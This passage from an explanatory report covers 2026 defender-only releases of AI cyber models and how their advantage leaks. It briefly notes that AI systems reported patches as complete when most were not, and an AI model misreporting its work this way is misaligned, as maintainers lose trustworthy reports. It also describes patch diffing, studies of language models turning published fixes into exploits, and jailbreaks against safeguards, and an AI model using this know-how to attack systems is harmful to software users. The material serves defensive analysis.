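# How Defender-Only Releases of AI Cyber Capabilities Leak

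## What a defender-only release is and what can leak from it

In a defender-only release, the developer of an AI model gives it to chosen organisations that protect software and temporarily withholds it from everyone else. The best-known releases of this kind began in 2026. By then, language models could find serious security flaws in computer code and write attacks that exploit them, with little human help. Criminals can use the same skill to find flaws in other people's software that companies use to find flaws in their own. Developers hope that defenders who get the model early will fix the flaws before attackers have comparable help.

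Attackers can get part of what the defenders have well before the general release, for instance from a careless employee or from the repair itself, so the length of the head start doesn't depend only on the release date.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do what its makers did not intend. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a small mistake of this kind in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. V8 skipped a safety check when converting certain values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could turn into an unexpectedly large number. If a web page then used that number as a position in a list, V8 could wrongly treat the position as inside the list, and an attacker could read or overwrite memory that belonged to something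 else.

A finding is knowledge of where a flaw is, what causes it, and how to trigger it. A proof of concept is code that triggers the flaw and shows that it is real, but is not yet a working attack. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to gain access or control that its user should not have. Turning a proof of concept into an exploit can take a lot of work. The V8 flaw, for example, gave an attacker free access to one walled-off area of memory, but getting out of that area would generally take a second flaw, which OpenAI's model also found. A patch is the change to the program that removes the flaw, and it protects a computer only once somebody installs it there.

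A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix yet, and a zero-day attack exploits it before it is disclosed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) uses the word slightly more narrowly, for a flaw previously unknown to the software's developers. Once a fix is released or the flaw is disclosed, it is an n-day on every system that still lacks the fix. An n-day is often the better option for an attacker, because someone else has already found it.

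Whoever discovers a flaw usually confirms that it is real and reports it privately to the maintainers, the people responsible for the program, who write a fix. If several companies ship the same code, they may agree on an embargo, which keeps the flaw secret until a set date so that all of them can prepare. The maintainers then publish the fix, usually with an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws. Some users install it within hours, and some never do. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on the systems that need it. OpenAI's researchers, for example, validated the V8 flaw and reported it to Google, which fixed it under the catalogue number CVE-2026-15903.

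AI has sped up the beginning of this route much more than the rest. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching what the models find. OpenAI was in the same position in August. Alongside the V8 repair, it was still working to disclose over 400 flaws in the kernel (the core) of a popular operating system and get them fixed. Any of these flaws could help an intruder with limited rights on a machine gain more.

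### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company did not plan to make generally available. The twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

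On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security conditions before it got access. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA also had access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools, which is hard to reconcile with limiting access to a small group.

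Later in June, Anthropic released the same underlying model to everyone as Claude Fable 5 and to Glasswing members as Claude Mythos 5. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers watch for requests about cyberattacks and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic lifted those safeguards in Mythos 5. Since then, "withheld" has meant that only defenders get unblocked use of a model that anyone can otherwise rent.

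On 6 October, Anthropic made Glasswing part of a wider scheme. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, each with access to the strongest models, and security teams apply for the tier that suits their work. Pogorelec's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the company expects many firms doing defensive work to qualify for the lowest tier and aims to answer their applications within a few days.

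OpenAI introduced its programme, Daybreak, in May 2026 according to The Hacker News (2026), or in June according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. On 22 June OpenAI announced the full version of its model GPT-5.5-Cyber, which went to only about 30 partners at first, according to CyberMaterial. On 10 August OpenAI split access into Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for advanced research and authorised attacks, and put a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, into Red.

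The two tiers differ widely in how often the model carries out advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one exploit. In OpenAI's measurements, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of these requests, while the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% with Blue access and 1.5% without it.

GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Google now also lets vetted defenders use its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, through its Fairwind Program.

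Anthropic and OpenAI now sort their recipients, the organisations and individuals with early access, as follows.

| Tier | Who can get in | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams at businesses, universities, nonprofits and governments; infrastructure operators; open-source maintainers; individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, finding and confirming flaws |
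| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, after a review of up to a few weeks | Also simulated attacks on systems they may test; real-time blocks remain on ransomware and high-risk safety systems |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | A limited group with authority to test systems such as power grids or interbank networks; existing Glasswing members | The fewest blocks; Anthropic reviews applicants with the US government |
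| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | General models with safeguards suited to defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations doing advanced research or testing | The specialised cyber models |

As of December 2026, the current models are Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security teams can apply for that model through the Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists through a separate programme. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of Red customers, and said on 5 November that all Red customers would get it over the coming weeks. OpenAI also lets approved partners build its cyber models into their own security products and managed services, so the partners' customers benefit from the models without applying for access.

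### Four things that can leak

The most obvious thing that can leak is use of the model. Someone outside the programme gets in through a stolen or shared account, as people without authorisation did with Mythos Preview. The developer can end this access because recipients reach the model over a network and hold no copy of it. In an extreme case after the June launch, Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 for everybody in response to a US government export control directive, then later restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. Closing an account prevents its user from extracting more from the model, but does not recover what they have already extracted.

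The tiers also limit what a thief can do with a stolen login. Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. For users outside the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt, while under Defense Access they blocked 46 at some point and let four succeed, as Pogorelec reports. This protection is only partial, because Defense Access exists so that people can look for flaws, and a thief could use it for that too. Both companies have also tightened their login requirements. OpenAI required hardware security keys for all individual Daybreak accounts from 1 September. Defense Access users have until 15 December to adopt phishing-resistant logins and give up API keys (long passwords that programs use), according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers'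 forum.

Outsiders can also get the same capability in two ways that involve no recipient. One is a jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on the model's public version. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic concedes that ruling them out altogether is probably impossible. The other is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic reports large-scale distillation attempts. It can cut off the competitor's access, but the competitor keeps whatever its model has learned, much as a thief would keep a stolen copy of the model.

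The model works with tools, which are programs that feed it code, run its tests and sort its reports. Anthropic built some to help Glasswing partners find flaws faster, and in June it began releasing them on request to trusted security teams. Nobody can take back a tool once it has been copied. But a tool does little without a capable model, so a leaked one might matter most towards the end of the defenders' head start, when attackers can use it with a comparable model.

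Findings are harder to contain than either. A finding may fit in one sentence that names a file and describes the mistake, and nobody can take it back from someone who has read it. The developer can monitor an account (Anthropic by default keeps 30 days of traffic from its Mythos models for that purpose), but it can't monitor a conversation between two engineers. Total secrecy wouldn't help either, because the finding has to reach the people who can fix the program. Anthropic included confidentiality protections in its agreements with Glasswing partners, at their request, and has since adapted them so that partners can share what they learn with other companies, regulators and open-source maintainers. The only remedy for a leaked finding is to fix the flaw, and the fix protects only the machines where it has been installed.

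The last thing that can leak is the knowledge that such a capability is possible, which the developer itself reveals on the day of the announcement. In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. A rival lab or hostile intelligence service learns from this that building such a capability is worth the effort, and the developer cannot take that knowledge back. But the announcement gives the rival no flaw or tool, so it still has to build the capability. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, with or without safeguards.

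### The defender-only window and the effective window

The defender-only window is the period in which a developer gives a model to chosen defenders and withholds it from everyone else. It is the nominal head start, and its start and end dates are enough to measure it. The effective window is the part of that period in which attackers actually lack the capability or the finding in question. A release therefore has a separate effective window for each flaw and another for the capability as a whole.

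If the defender-only window lasts *T* days and a finding reaches attackers on day *t*, the finding's effective window is the smaller of *t* and *T*, and it never reopens. It is zero if attackers knew the flaw from the start. The capability is different because the developer can revoke attackers' access to it. Suppose the defender-only window lasts 180 days and thieves use a recipient's account from day 40 to day 54, when the developer closes it. Attackers lacked the capability for 166 of the 180 days. But if the thieves found an unknown flaw on day 50, the window for that flaw ended that day, and closing the account four days later did not reopen it.

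Defenders rarely know *t*. Attackers keep quiet about what they have, and they may have found the flaw themselves (rediscovery), which leaves no leak to detect. The date a flaw became public is therefore only the latest date its effective window could have ended.

The Glasswing announcement contains an example of two windows closing at different times. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. The maintainers had patched it, and Anthropic published the technical details on 7 April. The effective window for that flaw had closed by then at the latest, and anyone who read the post could attack an OpenBSD machine without the update. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that proves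 the company already had the details but from which nobody can feasibly work them out. It promised to publish the details once a fix was in place. Unless somebody leaked or rediscovered one of those flaws, its effective window stayed open and its maintainers still had time to write the fix.

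## How a patch reveals the flaw it fixes

Publishing the fix also ends the effective window, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. They compare the program before and after the update to work out what was repaired, a technique known as patch diffing. This gives them an n-day without anyone leaking anything. Defender-only programmes make this more common because their purpose is to produce more fixes.

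### What the comparison shows

For open-source software, an attacker can compare the source code before and after a security fix. The fix is often only a few lines long, and the comparison shows which lines changed. Suppose Google repaired the V8 flaw by putting the missing check back. Anyone who reads the new line learns which conversion lacked the check and can guess that an undefined value used to get through. The attacker still has to write a web page that makes V8 perform that conversion on such a value, and then turn the error into an exploit, but no longer has to search the whole program for an unknown mistake.

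Source code also keeps the names of variables and functions. The fix may even come with a test that triggers the flaw, which maintainers add to catch the mistake if it returns. Outsiders often have only the fix to work from, according to a survey in *PoCEvolve* (2026), a paper on generating proofs of concept with language models.

Finding the flaw from a patch is harder when the program is compiled. Microsoft distributes Windows as machine instructions, without the source code. Compiling removes most of the names and can rearrange instructions even in parts that nobody edited, so a simple comparison shows differences all over the file. An attacker first has to find the file that contains the fix. *The Mythos We Have At Home* (Holmwood, 2026) reports over 28,000 file changes in the Windows update of April 2026. The attacker then needs a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs approximate source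 code.

In 2004, the security researcher Halvar Flake published *Structural Comparison of Executable Objects*, which describes a way to compare two versions of a program despite rearranged instructions. His method describes each function by its shape: how many blocks of code it has, how they connect, and how many other functions it calls. It pairs functions of the same shape in the two versions, then uses those pairs to match their neighbours. An analyst can then read the functions that still differ.

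Four years later, David Brumley and colleagues automated the next step, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. Many fixes add a check that rejects dangerous input. Their system calculated an input that the new check would reject and gave it to the old version, which lacked the check. This worked within minutes for five Microsoft programs. But it worked only on fixes that added a check, and turning a crash into control of a machine usually still required specialists.

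That work gave defenders time. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 n-days took attackers a month or more to exploit. The often-cited WannaCry attack of 2017 is a poor example of this delay. It came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, but its makers used an exploit that was stolen from the US National Security Agency and was older than the patch.

Language models now do much of the specialists' work. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand downloaded the changes in a set of security patches for React, a widely used web framework, and built a working exploit within half an hour with a language model's help. He estimates that experienced people used to need days to do this.

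### Anthropic's test on Firefox

One expert's half hour is little evidence of how often this works. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured it for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, using 18 security fixes that Mozilla shipped in February and March for SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Firefox is close to the best case for defenders because it downloads updates automatically and only needs a restart to install them.

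Each model worked in an isolated Linux environment with no internet access. It received the changed lines of source code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and two working copies of SpiderMonkey, one from before the fix and one from after. The researchers removed Mozilla's test for the flaw and withheld the advisory and the original bug report. They gave each model three attempts per flaw, each limited to three million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

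A proof of concept counted as a success if it crashed the old copy but not the new one, which showed that the model had hit the right flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 14 of the 18. Among Anthropic's publicly available models, tested with their safeguards switched off, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 2 and Opus 4.8 on 11.

Mythos Preview's first proof of concept took about 12 minutes, and 13 of the 14 were ready within 40 minutes. These times count the fastest of three attempts at each flaw and assume that all the attempts run in parallel. Mythos Preview was also more reliable than the others. When the researchers ran 50 attempts per flaw, it succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one.

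Next, the models had to turn a proof of concept into an exploit that could read a secret from a file JavaScript can't normally reach. As before, the exploit had to fail on the repaired copy. Mythos Preview wrote eight different exploits in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each, and the other two models wrote none.

Mythos Preview's first exploit took just under an hour. Mozilla's fixes appear in its public code before they are released, so an attacker who had given Mythos Preview the fix for that flaw as soon as it appeared would have had an exploit about 18 days before Firefox 148 came out. Across all 18 fixes, the median time between appearing in the public code and being released was 19 days.

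### The same test on Windows

For software without public source code, Xiao and colleagues tested the models on 21 Windows kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each flaw let someone with an ordinary account on a machine gain more rights. The models got what an attacker would have on the day of the update: the compiled files before and after, Microsoft's public list of function names, and its short advisory. They also got a decompiled version of the old file and a function-by-function comparison, which free tools had produced for all 21 flaws in about two hours.

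The models could test their code on a live Windows machine as a user with few rights. To check a result, the researchers compiled the code again and ran it on a fresh machine. A crash counted as a proof of concept, and an exploit had to give the user the rights of SYSTEM, the account with full control. A separate language model then reran the code and looked for cheating.

Mythos Preview used 18 of the 21 flaws to crash Windows, for about $2,200 in total. The first crash took 31 minutes, and all 18 took less than six hours. The public models were not far behind on this step. Opus 4.8 crashed Windows with 15 of the flaws, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 with 13 each.

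The gap was much wider for full exploits. Mythos Preview produced eight for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, while the public models produced none. Opus 4.8 came close several times. It could read and write kernel memory at will but couldn't combine these abilities to gain SYSTEM privileges.

Microsoft rates how likely each flaw is to be exploited, and many customers use these ratings to decide what to patch first. It had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 13 of those 14, and a full exploit for one rated unlikely. Ratings based on what human researchers find difficult may lead customers to delay the wrong patches.

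Xiao and colleagues compared these times with Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates, which is probably faster than most companies are at managing updates themselves. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's enrolled devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. They estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of the devices received the update.

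But the study left out or simplified several parts of a real attack. The researchers ran SpiderMonkey on its own, so the Firefox exploits didn't have to get past the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a hijacked web page and the rest of the computer. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine; the researchers chose that kind because success is easy to check. They didn't test finding targets, delivering the exploit or avoiding detection. They also told the models which changes to look at, whereas a real attacker has to pick the security fixes out of everything else in an update.

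### Tests with later models

Less than five months later, a model that anyone can download had overcome some of these limits. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM 5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. They asked the model to write a web page that, when opened in the full Firefox browser, would read a file from the visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

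GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each came out. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, reports that the model itself chose which fixes to work from and how to attack. It had up to 48 hours, and its fastest success took 12. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, but the researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests.

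On the most recent versions, the published fix gave the model only limited control of the browser. To reach files, the model needed a second, unpublished flaw, which it found again in every attempt. Ament and colleagues reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. They also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome and never succeeded, though they warn that better prompts or a stronger model might.

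Anthropic had already reached a similar conclusion about GLM 5.3, judging that, like Mythos Preview, it is strong at building complete exploits without human help (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). An attacker therefore no longer needs a restricted model to turn a published fix into an exploit. For this use, the effective window had closed by the end of August at the latest, less than five months after Anthropic announced Glasswing.

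*“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026), in which Anyday Security advertises a database of exploits for defenders, reports a broader test. The company gave GLM 5.3 the advisory and the patch for each of several hundred flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and the Linux kernel. The model reached at least a repeatable crash on more than 200. Anyday doesn't say exactly how many flaws it tried, so the success rate is unknown. In some cases the model also built a working exploit, at a median cost of $25.42, and for 80% of those flaws no public exploit existed for it to copy.

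In May, before Anthropic published its study, Holmwood single-handedly built a system that compares Windows updates and passes the results to a commercial language model. It produced a working exploit for about $300. Automated patch diffing can still go wrong when the software collects files, however. Holmwood first matched the exploit to a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in April, but a day later he found that his software had fetched the wrong old version of the file. The exploit worked on a different version of the program from the one he had meant to test.

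The newest restricted models may need patches less. OpenAI's cyber model produced exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws that it found by searching the code. The run cost $1.2 million, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts that at roughly $1,280 per flaw, less than the $2,000 per Windows exploit for Mythos Preview in June, when the model had the patch to guide it. The comparison isn't fair, because Linux source code is public and the models are different. Still, if search becomes this cheap for attackers too, withholding or disguising a patch will protect users less.

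Attackers already automate the process of turning patches into exploits. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* that Google's threat researchers found an AI system on an attacker's server that monitored popular web applications for security updates. The system compared the code before and after each update, wrote an exploit and launched it, with no human involved.

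### Hundreds of fixes on one day

Microsoft publishes most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday. A typical month in 2025 had around 100. The July 2026 release set a record, with 569 fixes according to Tenable's *Microsoft’s July 2026 Patch Tuesday addresses 569 CVEs* (2026). Paganini (2026) notes in *Patch Tuesday security updates for July 2026, the largest update ever* that the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys and reports flaws, counted 621. That count excludes roughly 480 more in Microsoft's Edge browser and Chromium, the open-source project behind it. The previous record, set in June, was 198.

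July's record did not last long. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports nearly 1,000 fixes in September and over 1,400 in October. Microsoft fixed another 1,093 flaws in November, bringing the year's total above 5,100, according to *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026). Microsoft credits AI with finding so many flaws.

For the effective window, this means that hundreds of flaws become discoverable on the same afternoon. Xiao and colleagues write that one person can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. Their own figures don't quite support that, since eight exploits from 21 patches cost $15,700. In November, 535 of Microsoft's fixes concerned flaws that let an attacker gain more rights. At the success rate and price of the June test, trying all of them would yield about 200 exploits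 for about $400,000. (The 21 flaws in the test were all in the kernel, so the true rate could be quite different.)

An attacker needs far fewer than 200, however, and can choose which ones to use. Childs (2026), in *The November 2026 Security Update Review*, counted 30 flaws in the November release that an attacker could exploit over a network without an account or any user action. The October release had 59. The advisories help administrators decide what is urgent, but they also help attackers find such flaws.

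Childs also suggests that patches are now attackers' main source of flaws in closed programs like Windows. Only one of November's flaws was under attack when Microsoft fixed it, and he thinks this is because AI is better at working backwards from patches than at finding new flaws in closed software. One month's figures aren't enough to show whether he is right, but Anthropic's Windows results fit his claim that AI is good at working backwards from patches.

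Large batches also help defenders, because Windows updates are cumulative and a single installation closes hundreds of flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft's Patching*, sees the record numbers as a case of AI helping defenders more than attackers. That is true of machines that install the update promptly, but two weeks after one release, fewer than half of the business devices in a Microsoft sample had installed it, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026). A company that delays a large update because of one faulty component leaves open all the flaws the update would fix.

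### Fixes that miss part of the flaw

Installing the update doesn't protect users if the fix is incomplete. A programmer may block the input in the original bug report but overlook another way to trigger the same flaw. Anyone who compares the old and new versions can then see which part of the program was weak and what the new check covers, and look for what it misses. An attacker who finds a gap has a zero-day, because the maintainers believe they have fixed the problem.

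Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had AI systems take turns attacking and repairing the same software. Most of the five test programs contained real, publicly unknown flaws that the researchers had found themselves, so the models couldn't look up the answers. In each exchange the attacking model could read the defender's patch, and changes to the software carried over from one round to the next.

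The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender moved first and submitted new code. A round also counted as an attacker win if the repair didn't compile or broke the program's normal functions, so some of those wins may not have involved getting past a patch. The researchers examined only five rounds in detail. In one, a test confirmed that the patch had stopped the original exploit. The attacking model read the patch, and a later test showed a successful attack.

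Heldt and colleagues isolated the problem better by looking at periods in which the original exploit no longer worked and the code wasn't changing, then trying other exploits. At least one succeeded in 92 of 524 such periods (about 18%), which shows that stopping the original exploit is a weak test of a repair. The figure can't be used to estimate how often vendors' published fixes are incomplete, because some of the code was unfinished work and many of the periods came from the same sessions.

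AI systems also overrate their own fixes. On the unpublished flaws, systems reported a complete fix 12 times, and 9 of those fixes got less than full marks. As AI systems write more of the fixes, maintainers who test a fix only against the original exploit before publishing it may draw attention to a flaw that is still there.

### Faster updates and stronger defences

Browser makers have responded by releasing updates more often, which shortens the time between a fix appearing in public code and reaching users. Mozilla moved Firefox's small updates from monthly to roughly weekly, and Chrome now updates weekly too. But a week is still more than enough time for an attack that takes between 12 and 48 hours. The six Firefox versions that GLM 5.3 attacked came out over about 40 days, which is already close to one a week.

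For Windows, a faster schedule would instead shorten the wait between finishing a fix and publishing it, when someone could still leak the finding. Microsoft publishes the fix and the update together, so attackers can't study the fix before customers can install it, and the patch gap is only the time customers take to install the update. Microsoft already releases its most urgent fixes outside the monthly schedule. Adobe has moved to two releases a month, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026).

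Smaller, more frequent batches would also make it easier to follow a recommendation from Ament and colleagues that developers avoid patching several flaws at once if an attacker could chain them together. It is hard to see how anyone could check every combination in an update with a thousand fixes.

Microsoft can speed up installation by updating a running system without restarting it, which it calls hotpatching. On the Autopatch timetable, a device that receives an ordinary update on day 7 may not restart until day 11, so hotpatching could save it up to four days. It wouldn't shorten the first seven days, when the service offers the update to one group of devices after another. Companies stagger updates so that a faulty one doesn't stop every machine at once, and they would have to accept more of that risk to move faster.

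Xiao and colleagues expect a more lasting benefit from making flaws rarer and harder to exploit. Languages such as Rust prevent most of the memory errors behind browser and kernel exploits. Other defences, called mitigations, leave the error in place but block a common way of exploiting it. Hardware shadow stacks, for example, keep a protected record of where each function should return, so an attacker who overwrites the ordinary record can't redirect the program.

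The tests suggest that such barriers matter. On Windows, Opus 4.8 could crash the machine through 15 flaws but couldn't turn any of them into a full exploit, and even Mythos Preview got from a crash to full control in fewer than half of its cases. GLM 5.3 had to find a second flaw to get past Firefox's internal protections. These defences protect a machine even when its owner is late with an update, which faster releases can't do.

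They don't cover every kind of flaw, though. Attackers were already using the Outlook flaw when Microsoft fixed it in November. A specially made message file could make Outlook contact an attacker's server without showing the usual warning, giving away data that the attacker could use to log in as the victim. A missing warning is a mistake in the program's logic, which a programmer can make just as easily in Rust.

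## Public commits and silent fixes in open-source projects

Unlike Microsoft, open-source projects usually publish a fix before the update that contains it, because their developers write and review code in public. An attacker can then study the fix before users can install it.

### From a developer's change to a user's machine

A developer who fixes a bug in the Linux kernel emails the changed lines and an explanation to a public mailing list, where other developers review them. The maintainer of that part of the kernel then adds the change to a public copy of the code called a tree, such as netdev for networking. This makes the change a commit, a permanent entry in the project's history. The commit moves to the mainline kernel, which Linus Torvalds maintains, and to the stable branches, which are older versions that get only repairs. Distributions such as Ubuntu and Debian, which package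 Linux for users, build and test their own kernels with the fix. Users then install the new kernel and restart.

Anyone can read a kernel fix from the first email on, but each later step delays its arrival on devices, and phones are near the end of the chain. In a small sample, *Aftershock* (2026) found eight cases in which a fix had reached a Pixel phone, with a median delay of 181 days after the original commit. The phones were exposed during that delay. In nine other cases, the phone still lacked the fix.

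A fix in a software library similarly protects a program only once the program's developers switch to the new version. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covers 832 flaws in Java libraries. For about 82% of the 593 flaws with complete dates, the fixed version came out before the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. Developers could therefore usually have updated before the flaw was widely known, but few did. Of the 1,677 updates with known dates, 85% came after the entry, and half of those came more than 88 days after. These figures include only projects that eventually updated, so the typical delay is probably longer.

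### Dirty Frag, day by day

Dirty Frag is a pair of Linux flaws that became public in May 2026, a week after a related flaw called Copy Fail. Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory. Copy Fail let anyone with an ordinary account alter the copies of files they were only allowed to read. By altering a program that runs with full rights, they could take over the machine. According to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag*, the security firm Theori found the flaw with an AI tool after about an hour of scanning the kernel's cryptography code. Theori reported it on 23 March, the fix reached the mainline kernel on 1 April, and on 29 April Theori published the details and a proof of concept that gave full control.

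Dirty Frag does the same kind of damage through two networking components. The first, ESP, helps encrypt network traffic. Its flaw affects most distributions but requires a permission that Ubuntu sometimes blocks. The second, RxRPC, is used by a network file system and is missing from most distributions, but Ubuntu loads it by default. An exploit that combines the two flaws therefore works almost everywhere. Many administrators had just turned off the component behind Copy Fail, but that doesn't stop this exploit.

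Laovakul and Pawanawiwat's *Dirty Frag* reconstructs the sequence from the mailing lists. On 29 April the researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported the RxRPC flaw privately to the kernel's security team and posted a patch for it on the public netdev list. He did the same for the ESP flaw on 30 April. Nine hours later Kuan-Ting Chen, who had found the ESP flaw independently, reported it too. The public messages named the affected functions and described how the kernel wrote to shared memory without first making its own copy. The exploits stayed private, but from 30 April any subscriber could read about both flaws.

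On 4 May Chen posted a different fix for the ESP flaw, and the maintainers adopted it. Kim dates the commit 5 May, while Laovakul and Pawanawiwat say it reached the netdev tree on 7 May. Brad Spengler, a Linux security developer, then said publicly that the commit belonged to the same class as Copy Fail. A developer who signs as SiCk read the commit, saw how to attack the flaw, and published an exploit on 7 May.

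Kim had told the distributions only that day, when he sent the details and his exploit to linux-distros, a private list on which distributions prepare fixes together. The embargo ran until 12 May, but under its terms Kim would publish everything if someone else published an exploit. He did so within hours, with the distributions' agreement, and released an exploit that combined both flaws.

Kim announced that no patch existed. No distribution had one ready, but the ESP fix was already in the public tree, and defenders had trouble telling which commit it was. Daniel Tang (2026) replied with a list of five commits and asked whether together they fixed the problem. One of them was the 2017 change that had introduced the ESP flaw. By then, an attacker had already turned the correct commit into an exploit.

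On 8 May Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), who maintains the stable branches, wrote that the latest stable kernels fixed the ESP flaw but that no released kernel fixed the RxRPC flaw. The Record's *Dirty Frag* reports that AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had published patches and workarounds by then, while SUSE, Debian, Fedora and Amazon Linux were still preparing theirs. The RxRPC fix followed on 10 May. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that by 11 May Microsoft was seeing a few attacks that might have used either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail.

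The ESP repair also accidentally opened another path to the same kind of attack, now known as Fragnesia, as Kim explained in an analysis that Solar Designer (2026) posted to the public oss-security list on 13 May. By Kim's count, that path was open for about nine days. Incomplete security fixes in Linux used to go unnoticed for longer, most of them for 50 to 200 days, according to *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025). On 21 May, Kim (2026) announced in *Linux kernel* that netdev had accepted a patch for further variants that had become public in the meantime.

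### A broken embargo or ordinary work

Kim wrote that the embargo had been broken, and early news reports repeated it. SiCk (2026) disputed this the same evening in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, which says that SiCk worked from the public commit and Spengler's remark, had no contact with anyone under the embargo, didn't know about the 12 May date, and hadn't seen Kim's write-up or exploit. "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into," SiCk told iTnews in *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, adding that no AI was involved. Sam James (2026) of the Gentoo distribution, which takes part in linux-distros, thanked SiCk for correcting the record.

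SiCk's account is the more likely one, though nobody else can confirm what SiCk had seen. The timing looks odd because the exploit appeared on the day Kim told the distributions, but the commit was also public by then. SiCk's exploit attacks only the ESP flaw, while someone with Kim's message to linux-distros would have had both flaws and the way to combine them. SiCk's account covers only SiCk's own exploit, so someone else could still have leaked Kim's message, but there's no evidence of that.

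The dispute hardly affects the effective window for the ESP flaw, which ended on 7 May at the latest and may have ended on 30 April, when the description reached a public list. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat conclude that the embargo only ever protected Kim's exploit code, because anyone reading the lists could work out the flaw. The distributions had been promised five days and got less than one.

### Why maintainers keep quiet

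Some projects try to protect users with a silent fix, a security fix published without mentioning security. The fix for Copy Fail was one example. A reader could easily mistake it for routine cleanup, because the commit message described it as removing needless complexity and reverting most of an earlier change that had brought no benefit.

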